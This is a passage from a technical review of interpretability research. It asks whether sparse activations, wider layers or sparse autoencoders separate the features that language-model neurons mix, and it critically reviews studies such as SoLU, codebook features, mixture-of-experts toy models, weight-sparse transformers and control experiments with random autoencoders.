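Many researchers concluded from findings like these that single neurons are a poor unit for studying language models and looked for better ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated SiLU layers, for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task.

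Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and m is the difference between the scores it gives to the two words. To test a set of neurons C, Arora and colleagues fixed every other neuron at its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(∅) is the result with all neurons fixed at their averages. If the full model has a difference of 4, the fully fixed model has 0 and the circuit has 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should destroy the model's preference.

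To choose the neurons, they compared each sentence with a counterpart that differs in grammatical number, such as "The parent". A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences times the gradient of m with respect to that activation. They treated nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when calculating the gradient, which made the scores more reliable than an older method's. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four versions of the task and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 new pairs.

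About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. About as many features were needed when using sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues also found supporting results in two Gemma 2 models.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, after the write directions have mixed the neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because they have a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

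They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

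These interventions are strong evidence that single neurons can have identifiable effects on a model's answers. They don't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron that matters for state capitals may also matter for many unrelated tasks. Some of the descriptions suggest this, since one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also picked the 23 neurons for their descriptions, which makes the selection favourable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

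"Sparse" in their paper's title refers to the small number of neurons that matter for one task, not to activation sparsity. A task could depend on thousands of a ReLU layer's neurons even if few were active on each token, since different sentences could activate different neurons.

### Firing rate and interpretability

The most direct observational test of claim (c) would be to correlate how often each neuron in an ordinary language model fires with how interpretable it is. Nobody seems to have published such a correlation. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* says in its summary of the OpenAI study that explanation scores rise with sparsity, but it gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether "sparsity" refers to the firing rates of individual neurons.

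A correlation between how sparsely neurons fire and how interpretable they are would be hard to interpret even if someone measured it, partly because scoring methods can favour sparse neurons. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that the automated score from Bricken and colleagues uses much shorter text excerpts than OpenAI's and is therefore biased towards sparse activations. Rarely firing neurons also provide fewer examples to judge. A neuron that fires on 0.001% of tokens is active about 100 times in 10 million tokens, and if most of those activations come from a few documents, the subject the documents share could be mistaken for the feature the neuron responds to.

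Depth alone could produce a correlation between rare firing and interpretability. In OPT, firing rates vary greatly between layers, and in GPT-2 XL, explanation scores fall with depth. Suppose that early neurons fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.3 on average, while late neurons fire on 5% and score 0.1. Pooling the layers would make rare firing look like a cause of interpretability, even if the two were unrelated within each layer.

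Comparing neurons within one layer, as the GPT-2 study did, removes this problem, but the universal neurons had larger weights as well as lower firing rates, and the features they represent may be easier to recognise. Whole models also differ in more than sparsity. The OPT models vary in size, and the one with unusually dense activations also has a different arrangement of LayerNorm. Sparse firing doesn't guarantee meaningful neurons, since vision transformers trained on random pixels are sparse too. None of these comparisons varies activation sparsity alone.

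## Does training models to fire fewer neurons separate their features?

A more direct test of claim (c) is to change a model so that fewer of its units are active, then check whether those units have become easier to interpret. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2022, but most also changed something else, often the number of units. Extra units could separate features by themselves, by giving each feature more room.

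### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues kept the number of neurons the same and changed the activation function. GELU is approximately z · sigmoid(1.7z), where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each neuron's output depends only on its own pre-activation. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every pre-activation in the layer:

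$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 over the layer, so a strongly activated neuron leaves less for the others. For example, SoLU turns the pre-activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024). The strong neurons go from four times as active as the weak ones to about 80 times as active. The outputs are almost never exactly zero, so we can't measure sparsity by counting zeros as we would in a ReLU layer, but a few neurons account for nearly all of the activation.

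SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over several neurons. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, two features could both have pre-activation vectors of length 4. The first feature uses one neuron, with the vector (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the second uses four, with (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). SoLU reduces the 4 to about 3.5 and each 2 to about 0.44. This leaves the second feature's vector about a quarter as long as the first's, which creates pressure during training to put important features on single neurons.

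SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this performance loss by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Unfortunately, the LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It subtracts the average activation and rescales the result to a standard size. In the example with eight neurons, both vectors have length 2.8 after LayerNorm, so the spread-out feature is as strong as the other one again. The softmax denominator cancels out entirely:

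$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(z)) = \mathrm{LN}(z\,e^{z})$$

Later layers therefore receive features that look negligible to anyone who inspects the SoLU outputs.

Elhage and colleagues measured interpretability using the activations before the LayerNorm. They judged 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, one of the researchers read about 20 text excerpts on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The researcher had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

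In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

Some of the newly readable neurons passed a further check. One neuron in a one-layer model fired on text encoded in base64, which looks like random letters and digits. Neurons in such a model affect the output directly, so the researchers could read this neuron's effect from its weights. It made random-looking mixtures of upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely, as a base64 neuron should.

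SoLU adds no neurons, so the improvement can't come from having more of them. Sparser activations may not explain all of it either, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The test also looked only at strong activations. SoLU exaggerates the difference between strong and weak activations, so it could improve a neuron's score by pushing unrelated responses down into the range that nobody examined. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mostly for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand of its activations by hand. After the LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with left or right. (He knew which activations were which, so he may have been biased, but the effect was large.)

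In a note added later, they say they are more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with consistent strong activations would usually be monosemantic overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to have consistent strong activations. The evaluator least willing to ignore weak activations found the largest improvement, from about 20% to about 60%, which is evidence against this concern. However, even that evaluator saw only the activations before the LayerNorm.

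### Top-k rules and codebooks

A top-k rule keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the activations (3, 2, 0.5, 0.1) become (3, 0, 0, 0). The designer chooses how many units are active, whereas in a ReLU layer the number depends on training. The Spark Transformer's threshold approximates such a rule for neurons, but You et al. designed it to save computation.

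*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) used a top-k rule to make models more interpretable, applying it to many more units than the model has neurons. Each chosen layer was given a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The codebook compares the layer's activation vector a with every code by cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths) and replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes.

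Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The vector (2, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.89, 0.98 and 0.45 with them, so the codebook replaces it with (0.8, 0.6). It replaces (4, 2) with the same code, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A code is either on or off, so weak activations can't carry features as they can in a SoLU model.

Tamkin and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with known features. The task used a system with 100 numbered states, each leading at random to one of 10 others. The model read the state numbers one digit at a time and predicted the next digit. It had four layers with 128 neurons each, and the codebooks held 10,000 codes, with one active at a time.

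Some codes in the feed-forward layers fired on a single state, and others fired on one of the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. For each state, the researchers compared its code with the best neuron, using a threshold at which the neuron caught the same share of the state's appearances as the code. On average, 97.1% of the codes' activations were on the right state, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the active codes with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state.

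With one active code per codebook, the model became much worse at its task. In the text it generated, 64% of the steps from one state to the next were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. A version with 20,000 codes and 128 active at a time reached 96%, but the researchers analysed the version with one active code, and their cleanest result comes from that version.

They also added codebooks to a language model with 410 million parameters. With eight active codes for each attention head, its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes again beat the best neurons, this time matching simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision on average. But this comparison favours the codes, because the researchers picked codes that seemed to have simple patterns, wrote a rule to describe each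 one, and then looked for neurons that matched the rule. If they had started with the clearest neurons and searched for matching codes, the neurons might have done better. These codes also came from attention heads, so they are weak evidence about feed-forward layers.

In the artificial task, a layer's 128 neurons could have represented 100 states with one neuron each, but not 686 combinations as well, while the codebook had more than enough codes for both. The experiment changed both the number of active units and the total number of units, so we can't tell which change separated the states.

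### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models now use a mixture of experts, which replaces a feed-forward layer with several networks called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them, which is another way to leave most of a model inactive.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy models in which each expert is a small copy of the ReLU output model, which compresses the features into a few dimensions and is trained to rebuild them. They concluded that models become more monosemantic as the share of active experts, which they call network sparsity, gets smaller.

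They use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, not that each neuron responds to one feature. The experts have no ReLU in their hidden layers either, so this experiment doesn't show what individual neurons would respond to.

Their main comparison used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, divided in different ways:

| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Share of experts active |
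|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The number of features per dimension, a measure of superposition, fell with each step down the table. But the last three models have almost the same share of active experts, so network sparsity can't explain the differences between them. The number and size of the experts did change. Features in different experts don't interfere when only one expert is active, so dividing the space among more experts leaves each feature with fewer others to interfere with.

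Another set of experiments kept one expert active and added more experts of the same size. This increased network sparsity but also gave the model more dimensions. With two features and one dimension per expert, for example, adding a second expert lets each feature have its own dimension. The added dimensions could explain these results just as well as sparser activation.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an extreme version of this. If at most two of 20 features are ever active at once, a model can have a two-dimensional expert for each of the 190 possible pairs and a router that chooses the right one. The features never overlap, but the model uses 380 dimensions to represent 20 features.

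Here too, the models with less overlap performed worse. The ordinary model had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity because superposition let it store more features, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Not every expert specialised. Across 100 trained models with 10 experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition. Initialising each router so that every expert was assigned a set of features reduced this number to 335.

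### Sparse weights

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons fire, whereas weight sparsity limits how many connections each neuron has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. If a token's vector has 2,000 entries, a neuron in such a model takes input from about two of them on average.

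Jermyn and colleagues found that sparse weights badly hurt their toy models, but they removed connections at random before training. In the newer models, training influences which connections remain.

Gao and colleagues judged interpretability mainly by the size of the circuits needed for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task while every other unit was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

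The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they may do other things too. The researchers checked the circuit's units on the full training data and found that only some were exactly monosemantic.

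These models use GELU, but their activations are sparse because a separate rule leaves only about one in four nonzero. They are still much less sparse than those in T5-Base, where 2.7% are nonzero.

Sparser weights, sparser activations or greater width could therefore have made the circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues emphasise weight sparsity, and in models of the same size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but worsened predictions. It also made the token vectors sparser, so the activations changed even when the researchers meant to change only the weights. Widening a model without increasing its number of nonzero weights, which gives it more neurons with fewer connections each, improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

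They also report that weight sparsity let them use more active units "without collapsing into polysemantic features". This suggests that features mix when too many units are active, as claim (c) predicts, but that the number of units that can be active before this happens depends on how sparse the weights are. A model with dense weights might need far sparser activations to keep its features separate.

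The weight-sparse models still spread some concepts over several units that also had other roles, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that much wider models would remove it. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, so much wider versions would be very expensive.

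A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning of their own, which isn't true of dense models. Claim (c) is about neurons, so this is a different kind of evidence.

### Parity bottlenecks

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, returned to sparse activations and looked for a cheaper way to provide many more units. They placed a bottleneck in front of each feed-forward layer, which replaces the token's vector x with a weighted sum of a few directions:

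$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,\phi_i$$

In most of their models, S contains 48 directions out of about 33,000, so roughly 0.15% of the units are active. The feed-forward layer receives nothing else, so any feature it uses must be encoded in those 48 directions. Unlike a codebook, the bottleneck keeps a strength a_i for each direction.

Storing and searching 33,000 learned directions in every layer would be slow, so the model uses fixed directions instead. The first 1,024 or 2,048 are the coordinate axes of x. The model computes each of the others from its number in binary, where certain groups of bits give a plus sign if they contain an even number of ones and a minus sign otherwise.

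In a simplified version with four coordinates, the groups could be no bits, the second bit, the first bit, and both bits. The number 01 then gives the signs (+, −, +, −), and 10 gives (+, +, −, −). These two directions are exactly perpendicular. In the real models, the overlap between any two directions of length 1 is at most about 0.06 or 0.04, depending on the width. To avoid comparing x with all the directions, the model picks 16 coordinate axes and then 32 more directions from a set linked to those axes.

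Mack and colleagues compared the bottleneck's units with those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models, not with neurons. The bottleneck did better when a few units were used to predict a known property of the text. It also had almost no feature absorption, in which a unit for a general feature fails to fire because a more specific unit fires instead. It did worse when a language model had to explain what each unit responds to.

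They also tried to change the models' answers by editing active units, for instance from "he" to "she" after the name of an occupation. This took fewer edits with the bottleneck than with the sparse autoencoders. The model in these tests had two extra terms in its training loss, which had improved the scores in early experiments, so the bottleneck may not explain the whole advantage.

They estimate that such a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability, a far smaller increase than for weight-sparse models. Most of the increase comes from needing about 6.7 times as much training text. Because the directions take little compute to calculate, training took only about 1.2 times as long per token, compared with about three times as long for a bottleneck with learned directions.

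The sign of the strength a_i matters more for claim (c) than any of these scores. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same unit usually corresponded to unrelated concepts, and they split every unit into two, one for each sign, before testing the model. The original units were active on very few tokens but still usually responded to two unrelated concepts, like the opposite pairs in the toy models. A ReLU neuron couldn't combine features in this way because its output is never negative.

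The experiment's bottleneck also restricts only the inputs to the feed-forward neurons. Any number of these neurons can fire, and each can still respond to several of the 33,000 directions.

### Switching to ReLU and checking the neurons

None of these experiments tests ReLU itself. A direct test would be to switch a trained model from GELU or SiLU to ReLU, train it a little longer with the same number of neurons, and judge the neurons before and after. A control model would need the same extra training with its original activation function, and the judges would need to look at weak activations as well as strong ones.

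Suitable models already exist, such as the versions of Falcon and Llama that researchers converted to ReLU to save computation. Researchers could apply activation penalties of different strengths to produce a series of models that have the same width but fire increasingly sparsely. If claim (c) is right, neurons should become steadily more monosemantic along the series.

According to Chaudhari and colleagues, a related design called MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU and a router that takes sparsity into account to reduce polysemanticity. Because MoE-X changes the activation function, width and routing together, even a clear success wouldn't show how much ReLU contributed.

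### Sparser firing or more units?

Of these results, SoLU best fits the idea that sparser firing separates features, because the number of neurons didn't change. The evidence is still fairly weak, since the test ignored weak activations and the LayerNorm alone produced about half of the improvement. Gao and colleagues' report that features mix when too many units are active also supports the idea, though only within models whose weights are already very sparse.

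The mixture-of-experts results fit the explanation that features separate because there are more units per feature better than the explanation that they separate because activations are sparser. Superposition fell as the number of experts grew, even when the share of active experts hardly changed. The results from wider weight-sparse models also fit the first explanation, although the neurons in those models also had fewer connections. The parity bottleneck could support either explanation, because it has both far more units than an ordinary layer and far sparser activations.

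The most informative comparison is between one-hot neurons and codebooks, which both fire about as sparsely as possible. Bricken and colleagues found that their one-hot neurons were still polysemantic. Tamkin and colleagues allowed one active code in each codebook, and the codes matched single states almost perfectly. But the codebooks had 10,000 codes for fewer than 1,000 states and combinations, while a language model probably has far more features than neurons. The two tasks are too different for this to be a controlled comparison, though it agrees with the earlier calculation for one-hot neurons, which also depended on the number of features per neuron.

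Sparse firing was necessary as well as more units. The 10,000 codes lie in a space of 128 dimensions, so many different combinations of codes add up to the same vector. The activation vector determines which codes are active only if few of them are.

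## Can a wider sparse layer recover the features that neurons mix?

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a layer in a trained model, without changing the model itself. The autoencoder usually has many more units than the layer has neurons. If these units are easier to interpret than the neurons, the neurons were probably mixing features that the autoencoder's wider layer has separated.

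### The same operation with more units

The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues used takes the vector h of a layer's neuron activations on one token and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\right), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Each autoencoder unit has a read direction (a row of W_e), a threshold, and a write direction of length 1 (a column of W_d). A feed-forward layer performs the same operation, so if an autoencoder can separate overlapping features, a later layer of the model could plausibly do the same. Sparse optimisation is more powerful than an autoencoder, but Bricken and colleagues worried that it might recover features the model can't access.

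The toy networks stored features and read them back along the same directions, but this autoencoder can use different ones. Suppose two units have the write directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, reading along (1, 0) gives the first unit a false value of 0.8. Reading along (1, −1.33) gives it 0, and still gives 1 when only the first feature is present. Bricken and colleagues found that units with similar write directions had read directions tilted away from them in this way. With many more units than neurons, tilting can't remove all the interference, so the threshold has to suppress the rest.

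Training minimises

$$|h-\hat h|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

which is squared error plus an L1 penalty. The choice of loss matters because cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons even when activations are one-hot. Squared error doesn't reward sharing in the same way.

For example, suppose one unit, with no biases, has to represent two equally common features that never occur together, with perpendicular directions and strength 1. If the unit represents only the first feature, the squared error is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, averaging 0.5. If it points halfway between the two, the squared error is 0.5 on every input. The average errors are equal, but the average activation is 0.5 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so a small L1 penalty favours the monosemantic unit.

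A sparse layer separates features less well when their directions are similar. If two features are 60 degrees apart, a unit halfway between them has an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a unit that fires only on the first feature. When the sparsity penalty is small, sharing one unit is therefore better, so an autoencoder with too few units is still likely to merge similar features.

### Dictionaries for a one-layer transformer

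Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the single-block transformer described earlier, which has 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, taken after the ReLU. The autoencoders, also called dictionaries, had between 512 and 131,072 units.

The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 units. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 units never fired, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Excluding both groups left 3,636 units, or about seven for each neuron.

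One of these units responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fires. Its share rises from 25% when the unit is barely active to 98% when the unit is strongly active. The unit's write direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest of these weights are negative. The neuron whose activity most closely follows the unit's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would have missed this feature.

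As expected, the unit also makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is a useful check because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output.

To find out whether such units were typical, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random selection of units and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each out of 14, based on whether he could find an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it fitted the text that activated the unit or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median unit scored 12.

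Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU test. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 units and neurons, and only one person rated them, but a gap between 0 and 12 is hard to attribute to chance or to the rater's taste.

The units also had more predictable effects on the output than the neurons did. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit or neuron and then used it to judge whether that unit or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for units and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

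### How much of the layer the units explain

Interpretable units could still miss most of what the layer does. To test this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the share of the layer's benefit that remained:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

L_zero is the model's loss when all the neurons are set to zero. For example, if the loss is 4.0 originally, 5.0 with the neurons at zero, and 4.21 with the reconstruction, then the reconstruction recovers 79% of the difference between 5.0 and 4.0. The dictionary with 4,096 units recovered this share, and one with 131,072 units recovered 94.5%.

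These percentages probably overstate how good the dictionaries are. Setting every neuron to zero may damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers much of the loss. In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues call the percentage an overestimate and report that a transformer trained from scratch with a small feed-forward layer reached similar values. The calculation also includes units that nobody can interpret.

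### Does this show superposition in ReLU neurons?

The Arabic unit shows that a feature can be easy to read from a layer even when no single neuron corresponds to it. This doesn't prove superposition, because an autoencoder can also undo a rotation of features that don't overlap. For example, if two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, a feature of strength 1 adds a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ when the autoencoder's units align with the neurons and λ when they align with the features.

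The number of units is better evidence for superposition, since 3,636 features can't all have perpendicular directions in 512 dimensions. However, the number of units isn't the number of features. The dictionary with 512 units had one unit for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred units for the word "the" in different contexts.

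Some of these units may exist only because they lower the penalty. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics text" separately, along perpendicular directions. When both are present with strength 1, two units add a penalty of 2λ, while one unit for "the in physics text" adds only 1.41λ. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the model probably does represent some of the combinations, because this would let it make sharper predictions.

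If each feature had split into three units on average, the dictionary would still contain about 1,200 features, more than twice the number of neurons. Features would outnumber neurons unless each had split into more than seven units on average. I think this is fairly good evidence of superposition in this layer, provided that most of the units correspond to something the model represents. The argument also assumes that the activations are sums of separate directions, which may be false if some features are continuous families that no finite list of directions describes well.

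In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported training an autoencoder on a one-layer GELU model and finding that a significant fraction of the autoencoder's units were interpretable. 4% of the write directions were close to a single neuron, and 92% were spread over more than 10 neurons. The method therefore seems to work without ReLU in the model.

For claim (c), the experiment has the same problem as codebooks, because the units differ from the neurons in both number and sparsity. The 512-unit dictionary would be a better comparison because it has as many units as the layer has neurons. Some of its units clearly respond to base64, German or French, but Bricken and colleagues report blinded ratings only for the larger dictionary. If the smaller one did nearly as well, sparser activations would explain much of the improvement over neurons.

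### Autoencoders on random transformers

If autoencoders find features that a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on token vectors from the trained models, the same models before training, and versions with random weights that matched the trained weights in average size and spread.

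They scored 100 units from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens really activated the unit. Scores for trained and random models were often similar, particularly for the larger models. The test doesn't give everything a high score, since scores fell to around chance when they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

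However, units in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features.

Units that fire on single tokens probably explain much of the similarity in scores. If a unit fires only on the word "span", a language model can describe it perfectly and easily predict its activations. Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* make this argument and blame the evaluation method. One commenter bets that units from random models are much worse when people look at them closely. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the related problem that such scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the unit.

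Bricken and colleagues had already run a control of this kind, shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where automated scores separated trained from random models, but in the original appendix the random model has the higher median score. Human ratings favoured the trained model. Many units in the random model responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. When they left out the single-token units, the trained model scored higher on the automated test too.

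The result still weakens the evidence for learned superposition. A random transformer gives each token its own random vector, and because there are far more tokens than dimensions, these vectors overlap. An autoencoder can therefore find many readable, overlapping directions that training did not create. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve this structure from their input.

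Single-token units can't account for the Arabic unit, which responds to many tokens and raises the probability of the right ones. In the shuffled model, explanations of the units predicted their effects on the output no better than chance. So for the one-layer model, the units' effects on the output are better evidence than descriptions of when they fire that training created the features. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish whether people can describe a feature well from whether the network uses it.

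### Autoencoders with random directions

A different control keeps the trained language model but limits what the autoencoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to token vectors from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 units, about 160 of them active at a time. One version kept its write directions fixed at their random starting values. Another could turn each write direction, provided its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. A third kept its random read directions fixed and learned only the thresholds and write directions.

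| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one unit | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Write directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Write directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Read directions frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test measures whether changing the units can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The version with nearly frozen directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't be used to prove that an autoencoder has found a model's real features, though they say they are criticizing the tests and not autoencoders in general.

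The main comparison makes the random versions look slightly better than they are, because it takes the best one for each test, and no single random version matches the trained autoencoder on all of them. Across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer, the trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found a large gap in reconstruction outside language. On a model's summaries of satellite data, with 16 active units, trained directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and frozen ones left 22%.

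A "nearly frozen" direction can also learn more than the term suggests. If its cosine similarity to its starting point is 0.8, its similarity to a feature perpendicular to that starting point can still be 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a nearly frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature closely, but it could match the feature far better than a random direction would.

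Moreover, both versions with restricted write directions were free to learn their read directions, which determine when each unit fires. Explanations and concept prediction both depend on when units fire, so freezing the read directions is the more relevant control for these tests. With the read directions frozen, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7 on interpretability. That share is not negligible, but it is a much weaker result than 0.88. The small gap in concept prediction, 0.64 against 0.72, is harder to explain, though with over 70,000 units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

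The benchmark adds uncertainty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard suite of tests for autoencoders. He recommends against using two of its measures, and found the others noisier and less able to distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones than researchers had assumed. Similar scores could therefore hide a real difference in quality, and high scores are weaker evidence of quality.

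Korznikov and colleagues avoided these problems in an experiment with invented features. They represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained autoencoders with as many units as features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three types each recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

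So good reconstruction doesn't mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. But this was a hard case. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features create interference of around 0.45, nearly half the strength of a typical feature. A threshold can't reliably remove this interference without also removing real features. The four types of autoencoder also didn't include the one Bricken and colleagues used, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and nobody knows how crowded their transformer's layer is. Still, the result is a reason to expect dictionaries to miss many rare features.

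### Units that still mix features

Bricken and colleagues say that even the units that look best may have some polysemanticity hidden in their weak activations, where examples fitted the units' explanations less well. They suggest that a unit could point at a slight angle to the real feature and so respond weakly to other features that overlap with it.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how much four parts of speech share units in Gemma-2-2B. For each part of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. The four lists overlapped by about 38% for the entries of the model's own activation vectors and by about 18% for an autoencoder with roughly 16,000 units. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a unit's activation distinguishes the four parts of speech. The average score was 0.34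 for the model's own entries, 0.54 for that autoencoder, and 0.60 for one with about 65,000 units.

These figures are an improvement, but the remaining overlap doesn't prove that the units are polysemantic. A unit that responds to medical text would fire on both nouns and verbs, so it would count as shared even though it responds to a single feature. Selecting units by average activation also favours those that fire often, which are more likely to appear on every list. The entries of the model's activation vectors aren't ReLU neurons, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a ReLU layer mixes features.

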